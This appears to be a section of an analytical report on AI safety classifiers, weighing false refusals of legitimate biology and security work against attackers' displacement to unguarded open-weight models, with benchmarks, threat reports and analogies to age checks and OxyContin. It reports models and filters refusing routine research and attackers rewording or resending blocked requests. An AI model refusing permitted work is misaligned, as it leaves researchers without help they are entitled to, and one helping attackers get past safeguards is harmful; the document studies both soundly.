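A newer study in biology comes closer to measuring classifiers. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), 14 specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 "red-team" tasks, which hide a biological danger in an ordinary-looking request. One routine task asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as in research on antivenoms. One red-team task asks how to produce a protein, and only the attached file reveals that the protein is toxic.

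They ran each task three times on 16 configurations, each combining a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI with the software that lets it work as an agent. Across configurations, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for red-team tasks. Most refusals came from the provider's filters, which block a request before the model can reason about it. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%.

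Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than dangerous ones. The specialists had deliberately disguised the dangerous tasks, while many routine tasks contained words such as "pathogen" that can trigger a filter. The result suggests that filters react to wording, but not that they would miss an attacker who asked openly for help with a weapon.

The 74% is also not a false refusal rate for biologists in general. Wintermute and colleagues say that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", and developers could reasonably disagree about which ones to refuse. Many of the tasks resemble work that could be misused, so models would probably refuse a biologist's other requests less often. Developers now compete to advertise lower false refusal rates, but *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biological research prompts, points out that no shared evidence supports these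 claims for scientific work.

All 16 configurations used hosted models with filters, so the wide range means that a biologist blocked by the strictest provider may well get an answer from another large provider, without needing to switch to an open-weight model.

### Who leaves

Some blocked researchers say they are leaving or thinking about it. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a biomedical researcher who has subscribed for about three years is considering cancelling after the safeguards blocked an answer and stopped an overnight task. A virologist in Taiwan could not apply for verified access because their university has no institutional account, and says the policy is forcing them to move to other AI services. A diabetes researcher plans to go back to Claude.

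Claude is the only alternative anyone in the thread names, and it isn't an unguarded model. Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest in the biology tests. Other researchers stay despite the refusals. A doctoral student in immunology complains of being limited in half their work but still thinks OpenAI's model understands instructions better than its rivals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, who helped create the biology benchmark and was evidently still using leading models, as saying that "my daily experience is one of frustration" with them. But people who complain in public aren't a representative sample, and someone who threatens to cancel may not do so.

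Larger datasets show which answers users prefer. On LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, while refusals on ethical grounds won only 8%, or 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Refusals in which the model said it lacked the ability or information to answer did better, winning 16% of the time.

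Many of the ethical refusals may have been false refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks for categories such as violence, hate and illegal activity, found nothing to flag in 70% of the refused prompts. Some asked for a harmless joke or help with cheating in a video game. But Pasch warns that the tool can miss subtler problems, so the 70% is not a reliable measure of false refusals.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, use LMArena votes to build a discrete-choice model, which infers from people's choices how much they value different features of a product. Their model estimates whether users would send a risky prompt at all, and which AI model they would choose given the quality of its answers and its chance of refusing. Proprietary models give better answers and have larger market shares, but they refuse more often, which lets weaker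 open models compete for risky prompts. If all models had to follow the same moderation policy, the proprietary ones could gain market share.

This supports one part of the displacement argument, since it suggests that strict safeguards help weaker models gain users. But voting against a model on LMArena is easier than leaving it, because the voter has already seen both answers and doesn't have to cancel a subscription, learn a new system or accept worse answers to later questions. Malicious users also send risky prompts, so the result doesn't show how many legitimate users would leave.

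Data on actual use gives a different impression. OpenRouter is a service that lets software developers use many companies' models through one connection, which makes switching unusually easy. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper, estimates how customers responded to prices over 27 weeks. When one product's price rises by 10%, use of a similar product in the same group (open or proprietary) rises by about 1.3% on average, while use of a product in the other group rises by less than 0.1%.

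Lisk had to combine models into broader products because the prices of individual models hardly changed. The calculation also depends on an assumption about how much demand exists outside OpenRouter. The large difference between the two groups remains under small changes to that assumption, but the results become unstable under large ones.

A refusal also differs from a 10% price rise, which makes every answer more expensive but withholds none. A blocked customer could send that one request to an open model and keep using the proprietary model for everything else at the same price. Suppose proprietary models blocked 0.05% of their requests and every blocked request went to an open model. If all requests were the same size, the open models' share of OpenRouter traffic would rise only from 25% to about 25.04%. Market data might therefore barely change even if every blocked request moved to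 an open model.

To observe users leaving after a false refusal, a researcher would have to follow the same users before and after it and compare them with similar users who were not blocked. A developer can do part of this with its own records. It can see that an account has become inactive, but not whether the user moved to an unguarded model, chose another guarded one or gave up on the task.

### Age checks on pornography websites

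Researchers have studied this kind of movement after a different online restriction. Since 2023, 25 American states have passed laws requiring pornography websites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking all visitors, including adults, from most of these states. Two of its main competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws, so people could easily switch to a free, very similar site.

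*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) measured how age-verification laws affected Google searches. It used states without such laws to estimate what searches would have been without them. Over three months, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than this estimate and searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher. Searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location and so get around the block, were 23.6% higher.

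An earlier version, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), explains why these percentages don't show how many people moved. Google scales each search term to its own peak, so a 48% rise for one site does not cancel out a 51% fall for another. Searches for pornography in general also rose by 4.3%, although that doesn't necessarily mean people watched more of it.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users to measure time spent on pornography sites. They compared the change in users' weekly minutes after Pornhub's block with the change among users in states where Pornhub was still available.

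Of the time users had spent on the 25 most popular sites, about half was on sites that never restricted access. The table shows what happened to the other half in the second month after the block, with the closest equivalents for AI users.

| Time previously spent on restricted sites | Share | Closest equivalent after a false refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Continued on restricted sites, probably through a VPN | 59% | Getting the same model to answer by rewording the request |
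| Moved to sites that ignored the laws | 21% | Switching to an unguarded model |
| Stopped | 21% | Giving up or working without AI |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. Brown and colleagues could not observe VPN use directly, so they inferred it from the time people continued to spend on restricted sites. Their data also exclude private browsing and come mostly from desktop computers, although people watch most pornography on phones.

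Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, but total time on the top 25 sites fell by only about 10%, so looking at Pornhub alone would have been misleading. Searches can also mislead, since searches for XVideos rose by 48% while the results imply that time on the non-compliant sites rose by only about 21%. Part of this difference may arise because the 21% covers several sites, but a developer should still be careful about treating interest in open-weight models as evidence that users have moved to them.

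These percentages can't serve as estimates for AI. Someone who leaves Pornhub for XVideos gets much the same thing for free, while someone who leaves a leading AI model may have to accept worse answers. That would make AI users less likely to switch, and they may also have less reason to, because a false refusal usually blocks one request rather than the whole service. A biologist who faces repeated refusals is closer to the position of a blocked Pornhub user. But even with a close substitute available, only about a fifth of the restricted time moved to non-compliant sites.

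### What a departure costs

False refusals can harm security by delaying or preventing defensive work. Campbell and colleagues measured the refusals, but not the resulting delay or damage. In their methods, they describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which could have shown whether refusals hurt performance, but they report no result. Hugging Face, whose team switched to an open-weight model after hosted models refused to help, did not report a delay either.

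Switching to a model that answers can reduce the harm from a false refusal, as it did for Hugging Face, so false refusals may most hurt defenders whose employers allow only one provider.

False refusals could do more harm when an AI agent does the work, because an agent may stop where a person could reword the question. If a job has 20 steps and each has an independent 2% chance of a refusal, about a third of such jobs will have at least one. Campbell and colleagues worry that an agent could report that it has finished while leaving the system exposed. They did not test this, because their study covered only single exchanges.

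The total harm probably depends on a few serious cases. In the earlier example with an offset of 0.18, tightening the classifier would break even if each extra false refusal did, on average, about 1/13,700 as much harm as answering a malicious request. If only one in 100 of those refusals delayed important work and the rest did no harm, each delay would have to do about 1/137 as much harm as answering a malicious request to reach that average. That seems possible for a hospital under attack but very unlikely for a student's coding exercise. The refusal studies don't show how often either kind of delay happens.

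When a company moves to an open-weight model on its own computers, its departure can also reduce monitoring for misuse. If it moves to another hosted model, the new provider can still look for suspicious activity. The studies of refusals and switching above did not measure how much useful monitoring developers lose, or how many attackers work inside such companies or break into them.

Developers could also misjudge their classifiers after the most affected users leave. Suppose 1,000 users each send 100 requests. Fifty are biologists, who have 20% of their requests blocked, and the others are never blocked. The classifier then blocks 1% of all requests. If 30 of the biologists leave, the overall block rate falls to about 0.4%, even though the classifier is just as strict with those who remain. A developer that watches only this rate could mistake the drop for an improvement in the classifier.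 It would also have fewer real examples of legitimate biology requests to learn from.

Finally, legitimate users who switch may help pay for better unguarded models. Kireyev and Vitorino's results make this plausible, and Lisk's data allow a rough estimate of the money involved on OpenRouter. Open models there processed about 39 trillion tokens (word fragments) in around six months, which would be worth about $37 million at the sample's median price of $0.95 per million tokens. If refusals caused a tenth of this use, they would have brought in less than $4 million.

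That only gives a sense of scale, because the median covers both open and proprietary models and OpenRouter is only one part of the market. The money also may not reach the models' developers. Other companies can host an open-weight model and collect the fees, and a customer who downloads one to run privately may pay the developer nothing. Counting this as a harm of false refusals would require evidence that refusals caused the spending and that the money paid for a more capable unguarded model. Lisk measured use and prices, but did not measure either of these effects.

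## Whether malicious users move to unguarded models

The switching share in the formula, s, covers only malicious users, who won't all respond to a block in the same way. Some are opportunists who try whatever tool is at hand, such as a chatbot subscriber who asks for malware. Others belong to capable groups, including state hacking units and organised criminals, which can choose a model, pay for hardware and wait for results. A block that stops an opportunist may only delay these groups.

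### What it takes to switch

An attacker who leaves a guarded model has to find another that will answer, get it running and cope with its weaknesses. Companies that host open-weight models and charge per request remove some of these obstacles.

| Obstacle | Opportunist | Capable group | Effect of a hosting service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a model that answers | Has to know that such models exist | Can test many models | Offers many models in one place |
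| Hardware | Can run only small models at home | Can rent or buy chips | Runs the model for the customer |
| Technical skill | May fail to install or adapt a model | Has programmers | Provides a ready-made connection |
| Weaker answers | May not notice mistakes | Can check and correct them | None |
| Secrecy | May not think about it | Wants no outside records | Makes secrecy harder, because the service can keep records |

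Cost is a small obstacle for anyone who only wants to ask questions. In the eight-week laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the heaviest user of AI models used about 1.4 million tokens. At $0.95 per million, the median price in Lisk's OpenRouter sample, that would have cost about $1.33. An attack run by AI agents would use far more tokens.

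A model that answers doesn't look hard to find. In *RefusalBench*, the models refused 30.2% of the biology prompts overall, but the open-weight DeepSeek R1 refused none of the dual-use ones, which concern research that could also help someone make a weapon. Kumar's *BioCalibrate*, a paper from a weekend hackathon in April 2026, tested eight models, most of them open-weight, on 338 biology queries. On 41 of the queries (12.1%), at least one model refused while another complied.

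That 12.1% is a share of all queries, including those no model refused, so it understates how often a refused user could get an answer elsewhere. The most permissive model refused only about 2% of the most dangerous queries, so most of the queries that one model refused must have received an answer from another. Kumar sorted the answers by searching for typical phrases and did not test whether they were correct.

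A blocked attacker may also lose little quality on some tasks by switching to an unguarded model. Zhang's taxonomy of attackers cites a test that OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. The loss can be much larger on other tasks, as the exploit tests showed.

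Hosting probably helps opportunists more than it helps capable groups. An opportunist can pay a hosting company instead of finding hardware and skilled staff, but a group that wants to leave no records with an outside company has to run the model itself and so needs both.

### What threat reports record

AI companies' reports on the malicious users they catch describe some who kept using the same model after a refusal. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), by Google's threat intelligence team, describes government-backed groups that responded to refusals from Google's Gemini model by rewording the request or sending it again. Google judged these attempts unsuccessful. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a China-linked user who also stayed after a refusal and eventually got help.

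The November report also covered malware that APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, had used against Ukraine. The malware queried Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face's hosting service, so even a state group with plenty of resources used someone else's hardware. Refusals may not be why the group chose Qwen, because malware that calls a model automatically also needs one that is cheap and easy to reach.

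Other offenders made an effort to keep using guarded models. In early 2025, Microsoft took legal action against a network it calls Storm-2139, which used stolen customer credentials to get into hosted AI services and resold the access to people who made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Unfiltered image generators that run on a home computer were already available, so the offenders evidently thought the hosted ones were better or more convenient.

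Attackers can also use several models at once. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware, and that had also asked it how DeepSeek could automate more of the work. The hacker in Lawfare's account likewise used two companies' hosted models. The formula treats switching as a single move, but someone who already works with two models may just send a blocked request to the other one and keep using both.

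These cases show that malicious users stay, return and use open-weight models, but counting the cases would not show what share of users switch, because providers cannot observe attackers after they leave. Suppose a classifier blocks 100 attackers, of whom 60 move to an open-weight model and 40 stay and try five more times each. The provider would then record 200 further attempts, all from the 40 who stayed. A report based on those records would describe attackers as persistent, although most had left.

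The bias can also work the other way. When an attacker returns with a new account, the provider may mistake them for a new person and count the old account as someone who left.

A provider could still use its records to set an upper limit on s. If it blocks 1,000 malicious users and recognises 400 of them when they return, the other 600 may have moved to another model or given up, so s is at most 0.6. That limit holds only if none of the 400 also uses another model, and OpenAI's case suggests that some returning users do. Providers could improve the estimate by comparing lists of banned users, though this would identify only people who move between participating companies.

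Investigators who start with the victims avoid some of this bias because they can find attacks no matter which model the attacker used. In the APT28 case, they could identify the model because the malware had to call it. An attacker who uses a model to write malicious code and then deletes the conversation may leave no such trace, so this method probably misses many other uses.

### Model switching in the biology trials

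Uplift trials measure how much AI models help people by comparing participants who can use the models with participants who have only the internet. Two trials published in February 2026 let participants choose among several models, so they might have recorded what participants did after a model refused.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, did only one or the other. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Participants with AI access could use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic whenever they liked, and the most popular, Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled 33.5% of all messages.

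Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse. But the figure comes from AI annotators who looked for signs of difficulty in what participants wrote. A participant who met a refusal, switched to another model and never mentioned it would count as having had no difficulty, so the 89.6% could include many people who switched or none.

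Annotators in the study applied the label "LLM refusal" at least once to 24.7% of participants with AI. That number isn't a refusal rate, because they also applied the label to 22.1% of participants without AI, who had no model that could refuse them.

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post based partly on a chatbot's reading of the study, criticises the researchers for not tracking whether participants switched models after a refusal. The platform logged every message except those sent to one research tool, so the researchers could perhaps still count these switches.

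The study does show that switching between guarded models could have helped. In a test without human participants, two of four leading models refused most or all of the prompts in a long virology task.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that an obvious refusal may send determined users elsewhere, whereas a plausible but wrong answer keeps them busy. Their trial did not compare the two approaches. Wrong answers would also mislead vaccine researchers and anyone else the classifier mistook for an attacker.

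Hong and colleagues studied laboratory work instead of computer-based problems. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants used harmless materials to try tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The 77 people with AI could switch freely among models from three companies. OpenAI's models produced 41.7% of the tokens, Google's 32.6% and Anthropic's 25.7%.

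The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial can't show how people respond to a classifier's block. The token shares are also totals for the whole group, so they don't show whether each participant used all three companies' models or stayed with one.

The group without AI provides limited evidence about evasion. The researchers blocked AI tools on the devices they supplied and told these participants not to use AI elsewhere. Only 4 of 76 later reported having occasionally used it for help with the study. But unlike attackers, the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to the rules, and some may not have admitted breaking them.

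Both trials are more informative about what an attacker loses by switching from AI to web search. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical laboratory task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. At the central estimate, a novice with only the internet has about 70% of the chance of success that a novice with AI has. On the computer-based problems, the drop from over 17% to about 5% leaves less than 30% of that chance. In the formula, these fractions would be values of c for a blocked novice who falls back on the internet.

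The laboratory figure is very uncertain because only 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the main sequence of tasks. The models were also from mid-2025, and a novice who went back to web search from a newer model might lose much more.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a larger trial that also used the internet as its baseline. The trial invited over 7,000 people to help test an unreleased model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, and ended up with 527 usable teams of non-experts. This comparison measures how much the new model adds to web search. To estimate what a blocked attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model, researchers would also need a group using one.

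Adding such a group seems affordable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of Hong and colleagues' trial at $1.9 million, but says that most of this is fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place.

A trial could measure displacement by having the classifiers block harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. One group would have only the guarded model, a second would also have an open-weight model, and a third would have the guarded model with its classifiers off. The share of blocked participants who switched to the open-weight model would estimate s. Comparing the success of those who switched with that of the group without classifiers would help to estimate c. If 60% of 77 blocked participants switched, the estimate of s would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

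The participants would still be volunteers with no wish to hurt anyone, and the researchers would have offered them the alternative. Both differences from malicious users could change how readily they switch. The trial would be more informative about novices than about state groups.

### What happened when other routes to harm closed

Criminologists have long studied whether making crime harder in one place moves it elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. Crime had moved (displacement) in 26% of the 574 observations in these evaluations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or among targets that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

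The 26% measures how often any displacement appeared, not how many offenders moved, so it is not a switching share. Thirteen of the studies allow a closer comparison because they had enough data to compare displaced crime with prevented crime. When crime moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction, so the offset in the formula was usually below 1.

Crime can decrease outside a protected area when offenders overestimate how far the protection reaches. Similarly, an opportunist who meets one refusal from an AI model might assume that every model will refuse, or that someone is watching, which would lower s. Capable groups seem less likely to assume this because they can easily test other models.

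Displacement may also be more common than these studies suggest. Researchers usually look for it close to the protected area, so they can miss offenders who travel further or turn to a different crime. Distance also discourages burglars, but it doesn't affect someone choosing between two websites. The results give good reason to doubt that every malicious user would switch to an unguarded model, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many would.

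Steering locks on cars are a closer analogy for the difference between guarding one model and guarding many. West Germany required them on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and car theft fell sharply. Britain required them only on new cars from 1971. In *Crime as Opportunity* (1976), Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues found that British thieves then took fewer new cars and more old ones. A classifier on one company's model is like the British rule because it leaves other models unguarded. The German approach is much harder to copy for AI, since nobody can impose a classifier on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

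The painkiller OxyContin is a much more worrying case. People who misused it often crushed the tablets to get the whole dose at once, so in August 2010 the manufacturer replaced them with harder-to-crush ones. Like a classifier, the change blocked a dangerous use while leaving ordinary use possible.

*Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin* (Cicero, Ellis and Surratt, 2012) reports a survey of people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% before it was reformulated to deter abuse to 12.8% within two years. In follow-up interviews, 24% said they had found a way around the new formulation, and 66% said they had switched to another opioid, most often heroin. Taken directly, the 66% figure would put s at about 0.66.

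The effect on deaths was worse than that share suggests. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) estimated in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* that each death the change prevented was replaced by a heroin death, an offset of about 1. If two-thirds of all users switched, the alternative must have been about 1.5 times as deadly as the original (c ≈ 1.5). This figure is rough because the interviews covered people in treatment, while the estimate of deaths covered the whole country.

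A weaker AI model would normally have a c below 1, but the OxyContin case shows why c may depend on more than capability. An attacker who moves to a private copy of an open-weight model also escapes the account reviews that might have led to a ban or a warning to the victim. If those reviews would have stopped many attacks, escaping them could offset some of the lost capability.

The comparison with OxyContin fits some attackers better than others. People dependent on opioids feel ill without them, so they have a very strong reason to find a substitute. A state group ordered to break into a network may be about as persistent, but someone who asks a chatbot for malware out of curiosity probably isn't. Availability mattered too, since heroin deaths grew more in places where heroin had been easier to get before the change. Similarly, cheap hosting of open-weight models could raise s even among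 opportunists.

The share was lower for Pornhub, where about 21% of the restricted time moved to sites that ignored the law. For a classifier with a miss rate of 0.05 and an alternative 40% as useful, a switching share of 0.21 would cut the claimed twentyfold credit by more than half, to about 7.7. The credit would fall to about 3.3 with the 0.66 from the OxyContin interviews, and to about 2.3 if every blocked attacker switched. Neither 0.21 nor 0.66 measures what attackers do when an AI model refuses them.

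## Reducing false refusals without giving up protection

A fourth view is that developers can partly avoid the tradeoff between blocking harmful requests and driving users away with false refusals. Chemical plants reduce both missed hazards and false alarms by adding sensors and acting only when at least two out of three detect a hazard. AI developers have four ways to pursue a similar aim: training a more accurate classifier, passing blocked requests to a weaker model, loosening safeguards for vetted professionals, and giving partial answers instead of refusing.

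### A more accurate classifier

Anthropic calls its weapons classifiers "constitutional" because their training starts from a written set of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that permit some topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbid others, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example questions and answers for both kinds of topic, and the developer trains the classifier on them. The developer can change what the classifier blocks by rewriting the rules and training it again.

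The first prototype was hard to break but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then listed many more harmless topics, varied the training examples and recalibrated the thresholds, and the refusal rate fell to about 1.74%. The new version also let through fewer attacks from a sample that testers had used on the prototype, so both kinds of error seem to have fallen. However, the testers never had a chance to design attacks against the new version.

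The table gives the published refusal rates. The first three come from Sharma and colleagues and the last four from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Version | Refusals on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | about 44% | not reported |
| Improved version | about 1.74% | not reported |
| Version for chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | not reported |
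| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Production system, January 2026 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but 0.073% is a fairer baseline because they measured it themselves on a similar system. From that baseline, the refusal rate fell by about a third and the rate of serious vulnerabilities by almost three-quarters. The drop in vulnerabilities is uncertain because testers found only one serious vulnerability in the final system, in about 198,000 attempts.

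The final system is accurate partly because it combines two detectors. A probe, which takes very little compute, monitors the protected model's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The probe can be oversensitive because its score alone can't trigger a refusal. The two detectors' errors also overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

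A classifier with a low average refusal rate can still refuse specialists often. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than an ordinary classifier did. The rules about what to block also matter as much as the classifier's accuracy. All the systems in the table target weapons, whereas Fable 5 launched months later with almost all of biology blocked.

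In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail, got feedback from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, these changes cut biology fallbacks, where a weaker model answers a blocked request, by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology should now see far fewer fallbacks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 is still unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

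Anthropic published no miss rate for the old or new classifier, saying only that the new one "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. A small change in the miss rate could matter. The strict threshold in the earlier example had a miss rate of 0.01, an offset of 0.18 and about 500,000 false refusals per 1,000 malicious attempts. A revision that removed 85% of those refusals but raised the miss rate to 0.02 would add about as much harm from attackers as 8 answered malicious requests. It would still reduce total harm if the 425,000 refusals it removed had caused, on average, more than about 1/52,000 as much harm as an answered malicious request.

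L, the harm from false refusals, has probably fallen by much less than 85%. Someone with an everyday health question loses little when a weaker model answers it, but the classifier still blocks the researchers for whom a delay could do real damage. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published with the next model in September, describes the 85% more narrowly, as the drop for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If both descriptions are right, professional research requests caused at most about 15% of the original fallbacks, because they still trigger the classifier.

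For cybersecurity, Anthropic reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Some of that drop comes from a rule change. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. This probably gives up little protection, because weaker models could already find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In the formula, answering an attacker whom the classifier used to block adds 1 − s × c units of harm, so loosening the rules adds the least harm where alternatives are easy to reach and nearly as good.

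Outsiders have tested how hard these classifiers are to break. UK AISI and CAISI attacked various versions of the constitutional classifiers. Two outside organisations tested Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated attacks on them. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. The refusal rates and the 85% and 60% reductions are Anthropic's own figures.

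A more accurate classifier lowers the miss rate, L, or both. It doesn't directly change how many blocked attackers switch or what help they find, so in the earlier example the credit still can't exceed about 5.6.

### Fallback to a weaker model

Fallback to a weaker model keeps a blocked user on a service that the developer monitors. In its apps, Anthropic automatically reruns a blocked Fable 5 request on Opus 5 if it concerns biology or chemistry, and on Opus 4.8 if it concerns attack techniques. The user sees a notice naming the model that answered. The weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, but the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. Files and search results can also trigger it, so a user may lose the stronger model because of text they didn't type.

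Customers who connect their own software to the models through the API, Anthropic's programming interface, have to set up fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a stop reason and no answer. These customers can probably leave most easily, because their software can send the same request to another company. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before giving any answer, including those in biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A biologist whose software has no fallback may therefore pay for a false refusal.

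The weaker model can be almost as good as the stronger one for some work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects independent tests of Fable 5 from shortly after its launch. In a test of graduate-level science questions by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when each block counted as a failure.

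The loss is larger on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work by AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it worked on alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over, though the two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 24.7% for the older Fable 5, 29.0% for Opus 5 and 52.6% for Fable 5.1. By this measure, scientists using Fable 5 lost nothing by falling back to Opus 5, but those using Fable 5.1 could lose almost half their chance of success.

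The gap may keep growing, because a fallback model has to stay weak enough to be safe. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 needs no biology fallback because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could create significant risk. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's and sends its blocked requests to Opus 5. As long as Opus 5 remains the fallback, biologists whose requests are blocked won't benefit from newer Claude models. Open-weight models will keep improving and could become the better option for them.

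Malicious users also get an answer from the weaker model. Let f be the help it gives a blocked attacker who stays, as a share of the help the guarded model would have given:

effective PFD = m + (1 − m) × [s × c + (1 − s) × f]

In the earlier example, with a miss rate of 0.05, s of 0.6 and c of 0.3, the credit without fallback was about 4.5. If f is 0.1 and just as many attackers switch, fallback lowers the credit to about 3.9, because attackers who would have given up now get some help. If fallback leads more attackers to stay, the credit returns to 4.5 when s drops to 0.4 and rises to about 5.5 when s drops to 0.2. Fallback therefore reduces the risk from attackers only if it keeps enough of them from switching to models that would help them more.

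The value of f may be much lower than the weaker model's abilities would suggest, because Opus has its own safeguards and Anthropic can ban accounts that keep sending dangerous requests. Anthropic gives no figure for how much help Opus 5 provides. The independent tests measured ordinary science and office work, so they are more useful for estimating what legitimate users lose than for estimating f. They also used Opus 4.8 for biology and predate the August revision.

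Monitoring can drive users away too. Fable 5's users had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private test questions on those terms. Anthropic plans to let business customers store this data themselves and, by default, handle any human review of it. That removes one reason to leave, but companies would then be checking for malicious use by their own employees.

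### Verified access for professionals

Some professionals need the help that a classifier is meant to block. In the study of student cyber defenders, models refused more often when the prompt claimed that the work was authorised, since anyone can type such a claim. With verified access, the developer checks a person or organisation once, instead of relying on the prompt, and then loosens the safeguards on that account.

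Anthropic runs two such programmes. The Cyber Verification Program offers certain models with fewer restrictions for defensive security work. The Life Sciences Verification Program loosens only the biology safeguards, for organisations that do legitimate research. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had enrolled the first participants in a programme developed with the US government for its strongest models. Anthropic now offers a newer model through both verification programmes, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

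Scientists could gain a lot from access. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to 12 chosen targets, a common first step in making a drug, and two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory. Nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. Anthropic doesn't report what Opus 5 would have achieved alone. The results in an earlier announcement, *Claude accelerates protein design*, don't show this either, because they came from Mythos and Opus models together.

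There is much less evidence about the programmes themselves. Anthropic didn't say in its August and September announcements how many people have joined the biology programme, how long approval takes or whether participants would otherwise have left. A slow application would be useless to a security team already under attack, so defenders have to apply before they need access.

OpenAI's equivalent is called Trusted Access. Liu, who enrolled in its cybersecurity branch, describes it in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* as similar to Anthropic's. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, biology researchers complain that they can't join as individuals. One tried to register and says it was no help to someone working alone. Another says personal paid accounts are the most common arrangement in the life sciences.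 The first researcher to post worries that such rules will further disadvantage scientists in countries such as Brazil, who already have less equipment and computing power.

These are a few frustrated people, but Anthropic's programmes have similar limits. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it launched in September, although Anthropic was working with the US government to add foreign partners. Researchers in small or foreign laboratories may therefore have the most reason to try an unguarded model, and verified access does not reduce L for anyone it leaves out.

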